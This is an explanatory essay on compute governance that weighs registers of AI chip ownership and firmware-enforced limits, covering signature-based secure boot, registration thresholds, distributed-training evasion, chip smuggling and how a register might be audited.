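# Registering AI hardware and limiting it through firmware: can this govern privately owned compute?

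## What a register and a firmware limit would each have to do

Compute governance is the attempt to govern artificial intelligence through the computing hardware it runs on. Two of its proposals concern privately owned hardware. The first would require anyone who owns more than a set amount to enter it in a register, an official record of which chips or clusters exist, who owns them and where they are. The second would have manufacturers write limits into the chips' firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start it and control how it runs. A chip that had no valid licence, or was in a forbidden country, would then run slowly, stop or send a report.

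### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplication and addition in enormous quantities. The best-known is Nvidia's H100, which the field uses as a standard for measuring computing power. The size of a quantity of hardware in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calculates this in its *AI Chip Sales* database by comparing chips' peak 8-bit operations per second. One Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. These figures come from specification sheets, so real performance can differ.

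A single chip is of little use for a large model, so manufacturers mount several in a server, which is a computer built for data centres, and operators stack servers in racks. One Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). A cluster is a set of racks with connections fast enough for all the chips to work on one task. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

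Supporters of compute governance start from the fact that a chip can be in only one place, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2020 that chips are made from materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". The essay put the price of the leading chips at $10,000 to $40,000 each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the academic version of the argument: compute is detectable, because large training runs draw a great deal of power; excludable, because a government can deny somebody chips; and quantifiable, because operations per second can be measured.

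The chips also come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that TSMC depends on. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that, as of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced (0.00025 per cent) were high-end data-centre AI chips. A rule aimed at them could exclude the chips in phones, cars and washing machines.

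This is a good argument, but it applies only to new chips from a few firms, and it may not hold for long. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. New security features also take years to reach the market. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate ones. Ansari counts another four years before enough of the improved chips would be in use, and warns that the industry may be less concentrated by then.

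### Four different jobs

"Governing compute" can mean at least four things: knowing who holds the hardware, knowing where it is, limiting what it does, and stopping it. Writers often don't separate these. Ansari, for example, sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, which puts limiting and stopping under one heading. Limiting and stopping should be treated separately because wrongly stopping an owner's chips deprives them of a working data centre, a much greater loss than the speed or scale they would lose to a mistaken limit.

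Take a company that buys a hundred servers, registers them, and six months later quietly sells them to a buyer abroad.

A register does the first job, tracking who holds the hardware. The version Asterisk describes would start from the serial numbers that manufacturers already put on their chips, which are fairly hard to remove. It would pair each number with an owner, change the entry at every sale, and note which chips had broken or gone out of service. In the example, the company's entry was accurate until the secret sale. Because the sale doesn't change the register, somebody has to visit the data centre and find the racks empty to discover it.

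The register also covers the second question, where the hardware is, but it records only what the owner reported. Checking that location takes either an inspector or a signal from the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, concerns this kind of check. A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response means that the chip is nearby. The hundred servers could not respond quickly from another continent.

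Firmware or circuits in the chip would have to do the limiting and stopping. O'Gara and colleagues describe a limit on cluster size in which each chip would check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and would connect to no more than a permitted number. A regulator could raise or lower that number. The buyer abroad could then use the servers for small jobs but could not join them into a large cluster. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes building off-switches into the chip, mainly to counter theft and diversion. He argues that owners often install powerful chips in places with little oversight. With an offline licence, a signed file that permits one chip a fixed amount of use, the chip also stops by default unless someone renews the licence.

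Firmware cannot do the register's job, because a chip can prove its identity but not who owns it. Ownership is a legal fact, and a sale doesn't change the chip. A licensing office that wanted to cut off the buyer abroad would therefore first have to learn that the particular chip had been sold. CNAS, working from the engineering side, also concluded that on-chip mechanisms would need to be combined with ownership tracking and, where required, inspections for tampering. A register depends less strictly on a firmware limit, since it can work without one if officials can visit owners, fine them and confiscate their chips.

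Existing law does little of this. Ansari examined the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order, and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that all three relied on companies to report their own computing power.

### How a chip checks its firmware

Firmware is data in a memory chip, so whoever holds the device can in principle overwrite it. Manufacturers guard against this with digital signatures.

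A digital signature depends on two matching keys, which are numbers. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and places the public key in every chip. To sign a firmware file, the manufacturer first runs it through a fixed calculation that turns the whole file into one short number, its fingerprint. Even a small edit to the file changes the fingerprint. The manufacturer then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to sign a file.

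An example of the RSA method with toy numbers shows this. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the fingerprint of the genuine firmware is 4.

- *Signing.* The manufacturer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder is 16. That is the signature, and it travels with the file.
- *Checking.* The chip raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4. The chip also calculates the fingerprint from the file itself and gets 4. The numbers match, and the firmware runs.
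- *Cheating.* The owner edits the file to remove a limit, and its fingerprint becomes 5. The old signature still leads to 4. The numbers differ, and the edited firmware does not run.

The owner now needs a signature that leads to 5. That signature is 14, and the practical way to find it is with the private key. The key is easy to work out here because 33 is just 3 times 11. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to factor.

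Secure boot performs this check at start-up. The factory permanently writes the first instructions the chip runs into its memory. These instructions test the firmware's signature and run the firmware only if the signature is valid. An owner who wants different firmware must therefore use an attack that the mathematics of signatures doesn't prevent: getting hold of the manufacturer's private key, finding a mistake in genuinely signed firmware, or physically disturbing the chip during the test.

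In attestation, it is the chip that signs and an outsider who checks. The chip uses a secret key inside it to sign a statement of its identity and the firmware it runs. In the sequence O'Gara and colleagues set out, a protected part of the chip creates its own pair of keys and releases the public one. It later takes measurements, for instance of which firmware is loaded, and signs them with the private key. A regulator with the public key can confirm that the measurements came from that chip and that nobody altered them on the way. The regulator would normally send a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that the owner cannot resend a genuine response from last month.

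An owner can also stop the statements by unplugging the network cable, and a missing statement could mean either evasion or a broken router. This is one reason CNAS pairs attestation with an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If an owner refused a legally required check, their chips would eventually stop running.

CNAS points out that similar mechanisms already keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, let Google confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and help to prevent cheating in multiplayer video games. The iPhone and video game examples are closer to the case of a regulated AI chip, because the person holding the device may be trying to defeat the check. Google, by contrast, owns the chips it checks and wants the check to work. CNAS also says that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions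 of these mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

### Who would be on the register

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, according to public estimates by Epoch AI. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the last quarter of that year, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million, about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent. Everyone else, including smaller cloud companies and the AI developer xAI, had roughly a quarter.

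Five filings would therefore cover most of the world's AI computing power, but officials would learn much less from them about who was using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million. Both companies own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Colossus 1, for example, belongs to xAI, now part of SpaceX, which agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic. A register of owners would list xAI, and an official would need the rental contract to learn that Anthropic was running the machines.

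A real register would also add much to Epoch AI's numbers, which come largely from Nvidia's statements about its biggest customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits chips to companies "without strict legal/financial criteria" and does not cover where the chips are. The totals are also rising fast. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* in August 2026 that Epoch AI expected the number of chips to double about every nine months.

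The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. That is around half of one per cent of the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close the gap between Chinese companies and the largest American ones. For a regulator, the size of a training cluster may be a better comparison than the world total. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers typically trained their systems on more than 100,000 H100s. A register that was 99 per cent complete could still miss enough chips for a cluster of about that size, if one buyer gathered them.

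### Three kinds of owner

How well either tool works depends on what the owner is prepared to do. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, using "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round a mechanism, including an ordinary company dodging a rule. These settings correspond roughly to three kinds of owner. Compliant owners obey the rule. Covert owners break it in secret because they have something to lose if officials find out. Open owners, such as a government that has seized chips on its own territory, break it in plain view because nobody can punish them.

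Ansari instead divides adversaries by resources, into commercial firms, well-funded groups outside government, and states. This helps in judging how sophisticated an attack might be, but it helps less in choosing a defence, because a rich company may act covertly, and so may a state that wants to keep the benefits of a treaty it has signed. Against covert adversaries, it matters whether tampering leaves marks. Both CNAS and Ansari see a place for tamper-evident hardware, which shows lasting signs of interference but does not necessarily prevent it. CNAS adds the condition that somebody must be able to inspect the chips from time to time. An owner who defies the rules openly would not let an inspector in or care what the inspector found.

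A register gets most of its information from compliant owners. It gives inspectors a record to compare with the hardware they find when owners break the rules secretly, but it does almost nothing against owners who break them openly. A firmware limit could keep working in a building that officials cannot enter, which is where a regulator would most want it. But the owner of that building has physical access to the chip, plenty of time, whatever equipment they can afford, and no reason to hide an attempt to remove the limit.

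The whole scheme depends on what stops owners from changing devices they hold. The law is enough to stop a compliant owner. The risk of discovery deters a covert owner, and that risk depends on inspections and on tampering that leaves a trace. For an owner who tampers openly, the only obstacle is the difficulty of changing the device.

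## Setting the size of machine that must be registered

A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model, and its size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. Most designs for a register start with a size of run considered dangerous and work back to the amount of hardware that could complete it. That amount becomes the registration threshold, above which an owner must register. If the threshold is too high, an owner can train a dangerous model without registering, and if it is too low, officials spend their time on university laboratories and small firms.

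### Chips, clusters or megawatts

Whole data centres are the easiest thing to see from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. They may miss smaller ones.

Electricity is a poor measure of AI, however. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more than 80 per cent of data centres' power goes to work other than AI. A power threshold would therefore bring in many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could hold more than six times as much computing power after four years, and officials would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover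 machines with the same computing power.

A cluster is a more relevant unit to register, because a large training run normally needs many chips that can exchange data quickly. But the rule would have to define "connected". Two halls on one campus might count as one cluster or two, depending on the speed of the cable between them, so an owner could stay off the register by choosing a slower cable.

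Counting individual chips removes that choice. Scher and Thiergart prefer it for agreements between governments, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the chips and partly because a state could hide a medium-sized data centre. They calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and that about 500 data centres around the world already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. For a domestic rule, they think monitoring data centres may be enough, because owners are less likely to hide them.

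Registering every chip would create millions of entries, many of them for owners who could never train a large model. A register can avoid this by using one unit to decide who must register and another to decide what they must list. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), a submission to the US Commerce Department by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes that owners of large clusters register the individual chips in them. This exempts small owners and still gives inspectors a list of particular chips to look for.

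### From a training run to a number of chips

The number of chips a run needs is a division:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) when it stores each number in 16 binary digits. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this calculation uses an assumed 40 per cent of that speed. One H100 then completes roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds). A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 such chips to finish in that time, and a run of 10²⁴ needs about 320.

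Both answers depend heavily on the number format and the length of the run. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training. The table shows how many H100s an owner would need if the chips still achieved 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Size of run | 30 days, 16-bit | 90 days, 16-bit | 90 days, 8-bit | One year, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
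| 10²⁴ operations | 960 | 320 | 160 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 400 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 96,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 |

A well-drafted rule can stop owners from gaining an advantage through their choice of number format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, rates a chip by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 gets the same score whether the owner quotes 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

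Duration is harder, because a limit on hardware limits only speed, and an owner with fewer chips can compensate by running them for longer. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to assume a longest plausible run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) takes a formula for this from earlier work at Epoch AI. A run that goes on too long loses to a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. The longest sensible run, in years, is therefore 1 divided by the sum of the continuous yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. Rahman's present figures are 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold growth a year, respectively. As continuous rates these are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.66 and give a longest run of about four and a half months.

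For a treaty that slowed the whole field, Rahman assumes growth of 6, 50 and 3 per cent, which raises the limit to about two years. The better a regime holds back everybody else, the more time an evader has, and so the fewer chips it needs.

### The thresholds on offer

The United States came closest to a register of this kind. Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. It initially defined such a cluster as a set of machines in one data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

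The department published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Owners above the threshold would have sent a quarterly notice of their plans for the next six months, then answered the department's questions within 30 days. The rule kept the figure of 10²⁰ but no longer required the machines to be in one data centre. It also raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second (Mayer Brown, 2024), which would have exempted clusters with slower links. The rule did not specify a number format, so about 50,000 H100s would have reached the threshold if 8-bit operations were counted.

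The Department of Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. Failing to report could have brought a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*. The fine is less than half of what Rahman assumes a single H100 costs, so any deterrence would have come from the prison term.

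The order also separately required developers to report training runs that exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but the hardware threshold was too high to cover every cluster capable of such a run. As the table above shows, 32,000 H100s can complete one in 90 days, even though a cluster of that size reaches only a third of the hardware threshold. If a developer had failed to report the run, the hardware reports would not have alerted officials to it.

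The Future of Life Institute noticed the same problem. Its submission adopted the order's definition, but a footnote added that a 10²⁰ cluster could finish a 10²⁶ run in 11 days. The footnote suggested that 10¹⁹ might be more appropriate, because a cluster of that speed would need about a quarter of a year. These times assume that the chips never wait for data. At 40 per cent of top speed, the runs would take 29 days and about 290 days. An unregistered cluster just below even the lower threshold could therefore finish a 10²⁶ run in less than ten months.

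The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far stricter because it aims to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that such AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each government would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.

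The figure of 16 comes from the same calculation as before, dividing total operations by the chips' speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent of top speed, and find that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. They also wanted a limit that hobbyists would not cross by accident, and very few individuals own that many chips.

| Proposal | How the chips must be connected | Threshold in H100s (16-bit) | Time for a 10²⁶ run at the threshold |
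|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data centre | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 2024 Commerce Department rule | Over 300 gigabits per second | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Future of Life Institute's alternative | As in the order | 10,000 | 290 days |
| Scher and colleagues | In one place, or linked at over 25 gigabits per second, or working together | 16 | About 500 years |

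A threshold of 16 would make large unregistered runs impractically slow on any one cluster, but officials would struggle to enforce it. Scher and colleagues think that finding a site with 100,000 chips is easy and that 10,000 is probably manageable. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view by considering each enforcement task separately. They argue that officials can still track new chips from the factory and supervise known sites as the threshold falls, but that the search for hidden chips that owners already have fails first. They note that Epoch AI could trace about 78 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips to a company but had matched only 15 per cent to particular buildings, in a project that looked only for large buildings.

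Officials could have found most of the machines covered by the American threshold without a register. The treaty's threshold covers many smaller machines that, even with a register, officials would find only if the owners or sellers reported them. A threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 H100s looks more practical for a domestic register. It would easily cover any machine able to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but not one only large enough for 10²⁴.

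No American rule of this kind appears to have taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the Commerce Department's text as a proposal in November 2024, two months before the order behind it ended. The laws with computing thresholds that Rahman describes in 2026 apply to the people who train models. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting from developers of models above 10²⁶, but neither requires the owner of a cluster to register it.

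### When better methods need fewer chips

Any fixed threshold becomes less effective as developers find ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of this efficiency gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, or 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. Two years later, the same ability would take about 3,600 chips if efficiency grew threefold a year, about 900 if it grew sixfold, and nine if it grew sixtyfold. These estimates are so far apart that nobody can say with confidence how long a given threshold will last.

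The 2023 order's threshold for reporting a training run, 10²⁶ operations, would already have missed GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Rahman cites Epoch AI's estimate that the company trained it with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Regulators could revise the size threshold. The executive order directed the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions as necessary, and under the draft treaty the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. Quick revision helps, but each time the threshold is lowered, the newly covered owners are harder to find. Barnett thinks that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

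Another reply is that large owners can use better methods too. Scher and Thiergart describe this as a performance effect, in which whoever has the most computing power can combine it with the new methods and stay ahead. How reassuring this is depends on what the register is for. If officials want to know who is building the most capable models at any time, they can keep watching the largest clusters, and the threshold could even rise. If they are worried about a fixed ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall, because smaller owners will reach that ability a few years after the leaders.

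Training thresholds also do little about models that already exist. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. A register designed around training would therefore not show who was running a stolen or published copy.

Scher and colleagues propose to slow the improvement itself by restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep a threshold useful for decades. Barnett agrees that a government would need some restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. Such restrictions go far beyond asking owners to register their machines. A government that wants only a register should expect to lower the threshold regularly until lowering it further is no longer practical.

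### Splitting a run across small sites

An owner can also keep the same total number of chips but divide them among sites too small to register. Until recently this was of little use for training, because chips ordinarily work on different pieces of the data and combine their results after every step, over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more in a modern data centre. DiLoCo, a family of methods introduced in 2023, greatly reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. The sites can also compress the changes they send. In 2026 Covenant-72B's developers trained the model over the internet and compressed these messages 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

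Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulator to test whether such methods would defeat the institute's own treaty proposal. Each simulated site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. The run may last 740 days. The simulator starts from the operations the chips perform and subtracts what the evader loses by splitting the run. Infrequent averaging wastes between 2 and 10 per cent, and compression about 1 per cent. The largest loss usually occurs because the copies of the model learn from different data and diverge, which makes their average worse than a single well-coordinated model would be. After these losses, between 15 and 90 per cent of the useful work remains in most of the runs.

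The slow connections also mean that each site normally has to hold the whole model in its own memory. This makes the model too small for the amount of data it trains on, so much of the extra training achieves little. Rahman therefore reports a second figure, the size of an ordinary, well-planned run that would produce an equally good model.

| Operations after losses from splitting | Sites | Chips at each site | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned run |
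|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the treaty's ban) | 2 | 16 H100 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 34 | 16 GH200 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 16 GH200 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 50 A100 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (California's threshold) | 4,706 | 16 H100 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The GH200 and A100 are Nvidia chips with a lot of memory for their speed, which is why they suit an evader.

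In the first row, 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed in 8-bit arithmetic complete about 8 × 10²³ operations in 740 days, just short of the treaty's ban. Two such sites complete 1.6 × 10²⁴, though splitting the run between them loses about a fifth of that. So an evader with $1.6 million and two years could cross the ban's threshold, which the treaty's hardware limit is supposed to protect.

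The last row is much less alarming, because the evader spends $3.8 billion and runs 4,706 secret sites to get a model that a competent developer could match with about as many operations as GPT-4 took. Rahman objects that the second figure penalizes moderate cases too heavily, since developers often deliberately train small models for longer than the ideal because they are cheaper to run. But this model would train on 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size, which is far from moderate. The simulator is good evidence that split runs can cross the legal thresholds, but weaker evidence for Rahman's further conclusion that they can produce models as capable as today's best.

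The bigger configurations also rely on a large extrapolation. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type, took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about 200 times fewer than the configuration in the last row. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. It also assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of words or word fragments of fresh training text, more than developers have so far been able to collect from the open web, and goes undiscovered for two years. Rahman says that six-month runs would still exceed the relevant thresholds.

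Whether splitting a run across sites breaks the rules depends on how they are worded. The Commerce Department's definition of a cluster required links faster than 300 gigabits per second, so a hundred small sites connected by ordinary broadband would have counted as a hundred separate machines, none of which legally had to be registered. The treaty's definition also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", so Rahman's two sites are one cluster of 32 chips and the owner is violating the treaty. This wording matters for prosecuting evaders but doesn't help find them.

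### Making a split run harder to hide

Rahman recommends adding memory to the threshold. Fifty A100s have slightly less total computing speed than 16 H100s, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, against 1,280. If owners also had to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the largest model that would fit on an unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50 per cent more. A rich evader could pay that, but the extra sites would probably be a greater obstacle because each needs a building, deliveries and maintenance staff.

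Controls on the internet connection look much weaker. In the simulator, cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10²⁵ run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but American households download at 310 megabits per second on average, and a government is unlikely to slow them all to a thirtieth of that. Monitoring traffic would not help much either, because the sites can run on less than 40 megabits per second, and their operators can encrypt the traffic and vary its pattern until it resembles ordinary use.

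Staff and purchase records are more promising ways to detect this evasion. Hundreds of secret sites need a large staff, and Rahman suggests paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as American financial regulators do. Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as highly effective against private evaders but of little use against states, which can keep their staff out of a foreign regulator's reach. Investigators could also trace chip purchases. Banks and governments already look for criminals who split large cash payments to avoid a reporting limit, and somebody buying $441 million of chips in small lots would leave a similar trail.

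These replies all support a register that counts all of an owner's hardware, wherever it is. Splitting works because most proposed thresholds apply to one cluster at a time. With a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents per owner, Rahman's 101-site copy of GPT-4's training run, with 1,616 GH200s, would require registration even if no two sites were in the same city. The two-site run would still fall below the threshold, since it uses only 32 chips. To stay below a per-owner threshold, a larger evader would have to divide its purchases among many apparent owners as well as many buildings, and officials would need sales and transfer records good enough to show that those owners were really one.

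## Keeping the register true: identity, transfers and inspections

Whoever runs a chip register has to get accurate reports from people who have little reason of their own to send them, and detect false ones. A house buyer wants the land registry to record the sale because the entry protects their title, but a buyer of AI chips gains little from registering, and one who plans to break the rules would pay to stay out of the register.

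Most of the detailed work on this problem concerns American export controls, which forbid companies to send certain goods abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald wrote in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that BIS had no reliable way of knowing even where exported chips were supposed to be.

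### One chip from factory to scrap

The manufacturer makes the first entry, reporting the chip's serial number and, if the chip has a secret key inside, the matching public key. Because the secret key stays in the chip, attestation can show which entry belongs to that chip, even if someone moves its serial number label to another device. The register has to list chips as well as servers, because a server keeps its old number when technicians replace a failed chip.

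The seller reports the first sale, but the first buyer is often not the user. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell, and others from small resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they know that it intends to divert the chips.

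An entry can therefore name a buyer that is only a shell company. A Houston-area man pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle $160 million of Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors said he bought the chips from a North Carolina supplier through a shell company with almost no assets, and paid with more than $50 million in transfers that they traced to China. A register would have shown an ordinary sale between two American companies, while the buyer's bank records would have revealed much more.

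A seller's report alone is not enough to record a resale, since an owner who has smuggled the chips abroad could name any company as the buyer. If the buyer must confirm the sale, the smuggler needs an accomplice. The registrar could also require both reports within a week and fine the seller for a false one. But a smuggler could easily set up a shell company to confirm the sale. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) cites American officials who said that the Russian and Chinese militaries could set up a shell company in days, while investigators could take years to uncover smuggling. The registrar would therefore have to establish who really controls each company before accepting its confirmation.

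Relocation is harder to track because an owner who moves chips between its own buildings has no buyer to confirm the move. American record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign data centres with a special standing authorisation are an exception and must keep such logs and report twice a year. Even at these centres, chips could be gone for months before a report was due. Timed location checks could shorten that gap for chips that are switched on.

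Finally, the owner reports that the chip has failed, and the registrar closes the entry. A false report of failure is a simple way to get a working chip off the register, and officials don't have a good figure for how many failures to expect. Fist and Grunewald estimated about 5 per cent a year, based partly on failures in an older supercomputer. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 newer Nvidia chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or roughly five chips. For an owner of 100,000 chips, the two rates imply about 5,000 and 450 failures a year. If officials accepted the higher rate and the lower one was correct, the owner could falsely report about 4,500 working chips as failed every year without looking unusual. The registrar could prevent this by requiring the dead chip, or a receipt from the manufacturer that took it back.

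### Three designs for the register

Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024) examined a register that would start with manufacturers and add reports of later transfers. Fist and Grunewald proposed a narrower register of exported chips as the basis for random inspections. Under another proposal, an international non-profit would keep the register and also record who rents chips.

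| | Who runs it | Who files | Which chips | What happens to those who don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | Manufacturers, then organisations that transfer chips | High-end chips, possibly worldwide | Loss of American supplies |
| Fist and Grunewald | BIS | Exporters, then owners who resell, lose or destroy chips | Exported chips | Investigation, and possibly a ban on further purchases |
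| Non-profit register | An international body | Manufacturers, then buyers and sellers together | Chips useful for high-risk training | Lost deposits, and fines from national regulators |

The first step in Convergence Analysis' design looks easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. Later transfers are much harder. The United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them, and would have to expand the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this expansion.

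Fist and Grunewald avoid some of this by attaching the reporting duty to export licences that BIS would normally approve. But their register leaves out chips that stay in the United States. It would have had no entry for the chips in the Houston case, because the buyer acquired them in the United States and then lied on the shipping documents.

A non-profit body could cover every country that agreed to take part, but it would have no police and would need governments to punish offenders. Its most original feature is a refundable deposit of, say, 5 per cent of the chip's price, which the registered owner would get back over five years. On a $40,000 chip that is $2,000, or $400 a year. An unclaimed instalment would be a sign that the chip had probably left its recorded owner. The deposit would be a weak deterrent, because a smuggler could add $2,000 to the price.

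A government could combine these designs. Registration by the manufacturer costs little and covers every chip from a participating company, including those it designs for itself and never sells. Confirmation by both parties makes each later entry harder to fake. The deposit is less important, and a government with working courts may not need it.

### Comparing totals and sampling chips

An audit begins with a comparison between the number of chips made and the number accounted for:

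unexplained chips = chips made − registered holdings − chips in transit − confirmed scrap − exempt sales

Suppose a manufacturer makes a million chips in a year. Owners register 940,000, another 20,000 are in transit, 10,000 are scrap and 5,000 have gone to buyers too small to register. That leaves 25,000 chips unaccounted for. TSMC's production records could provide a separate check on the manufacturer's total. Comparing production with these records can reveal missing entries but not false ones, because a chip with a false entry is still counted.

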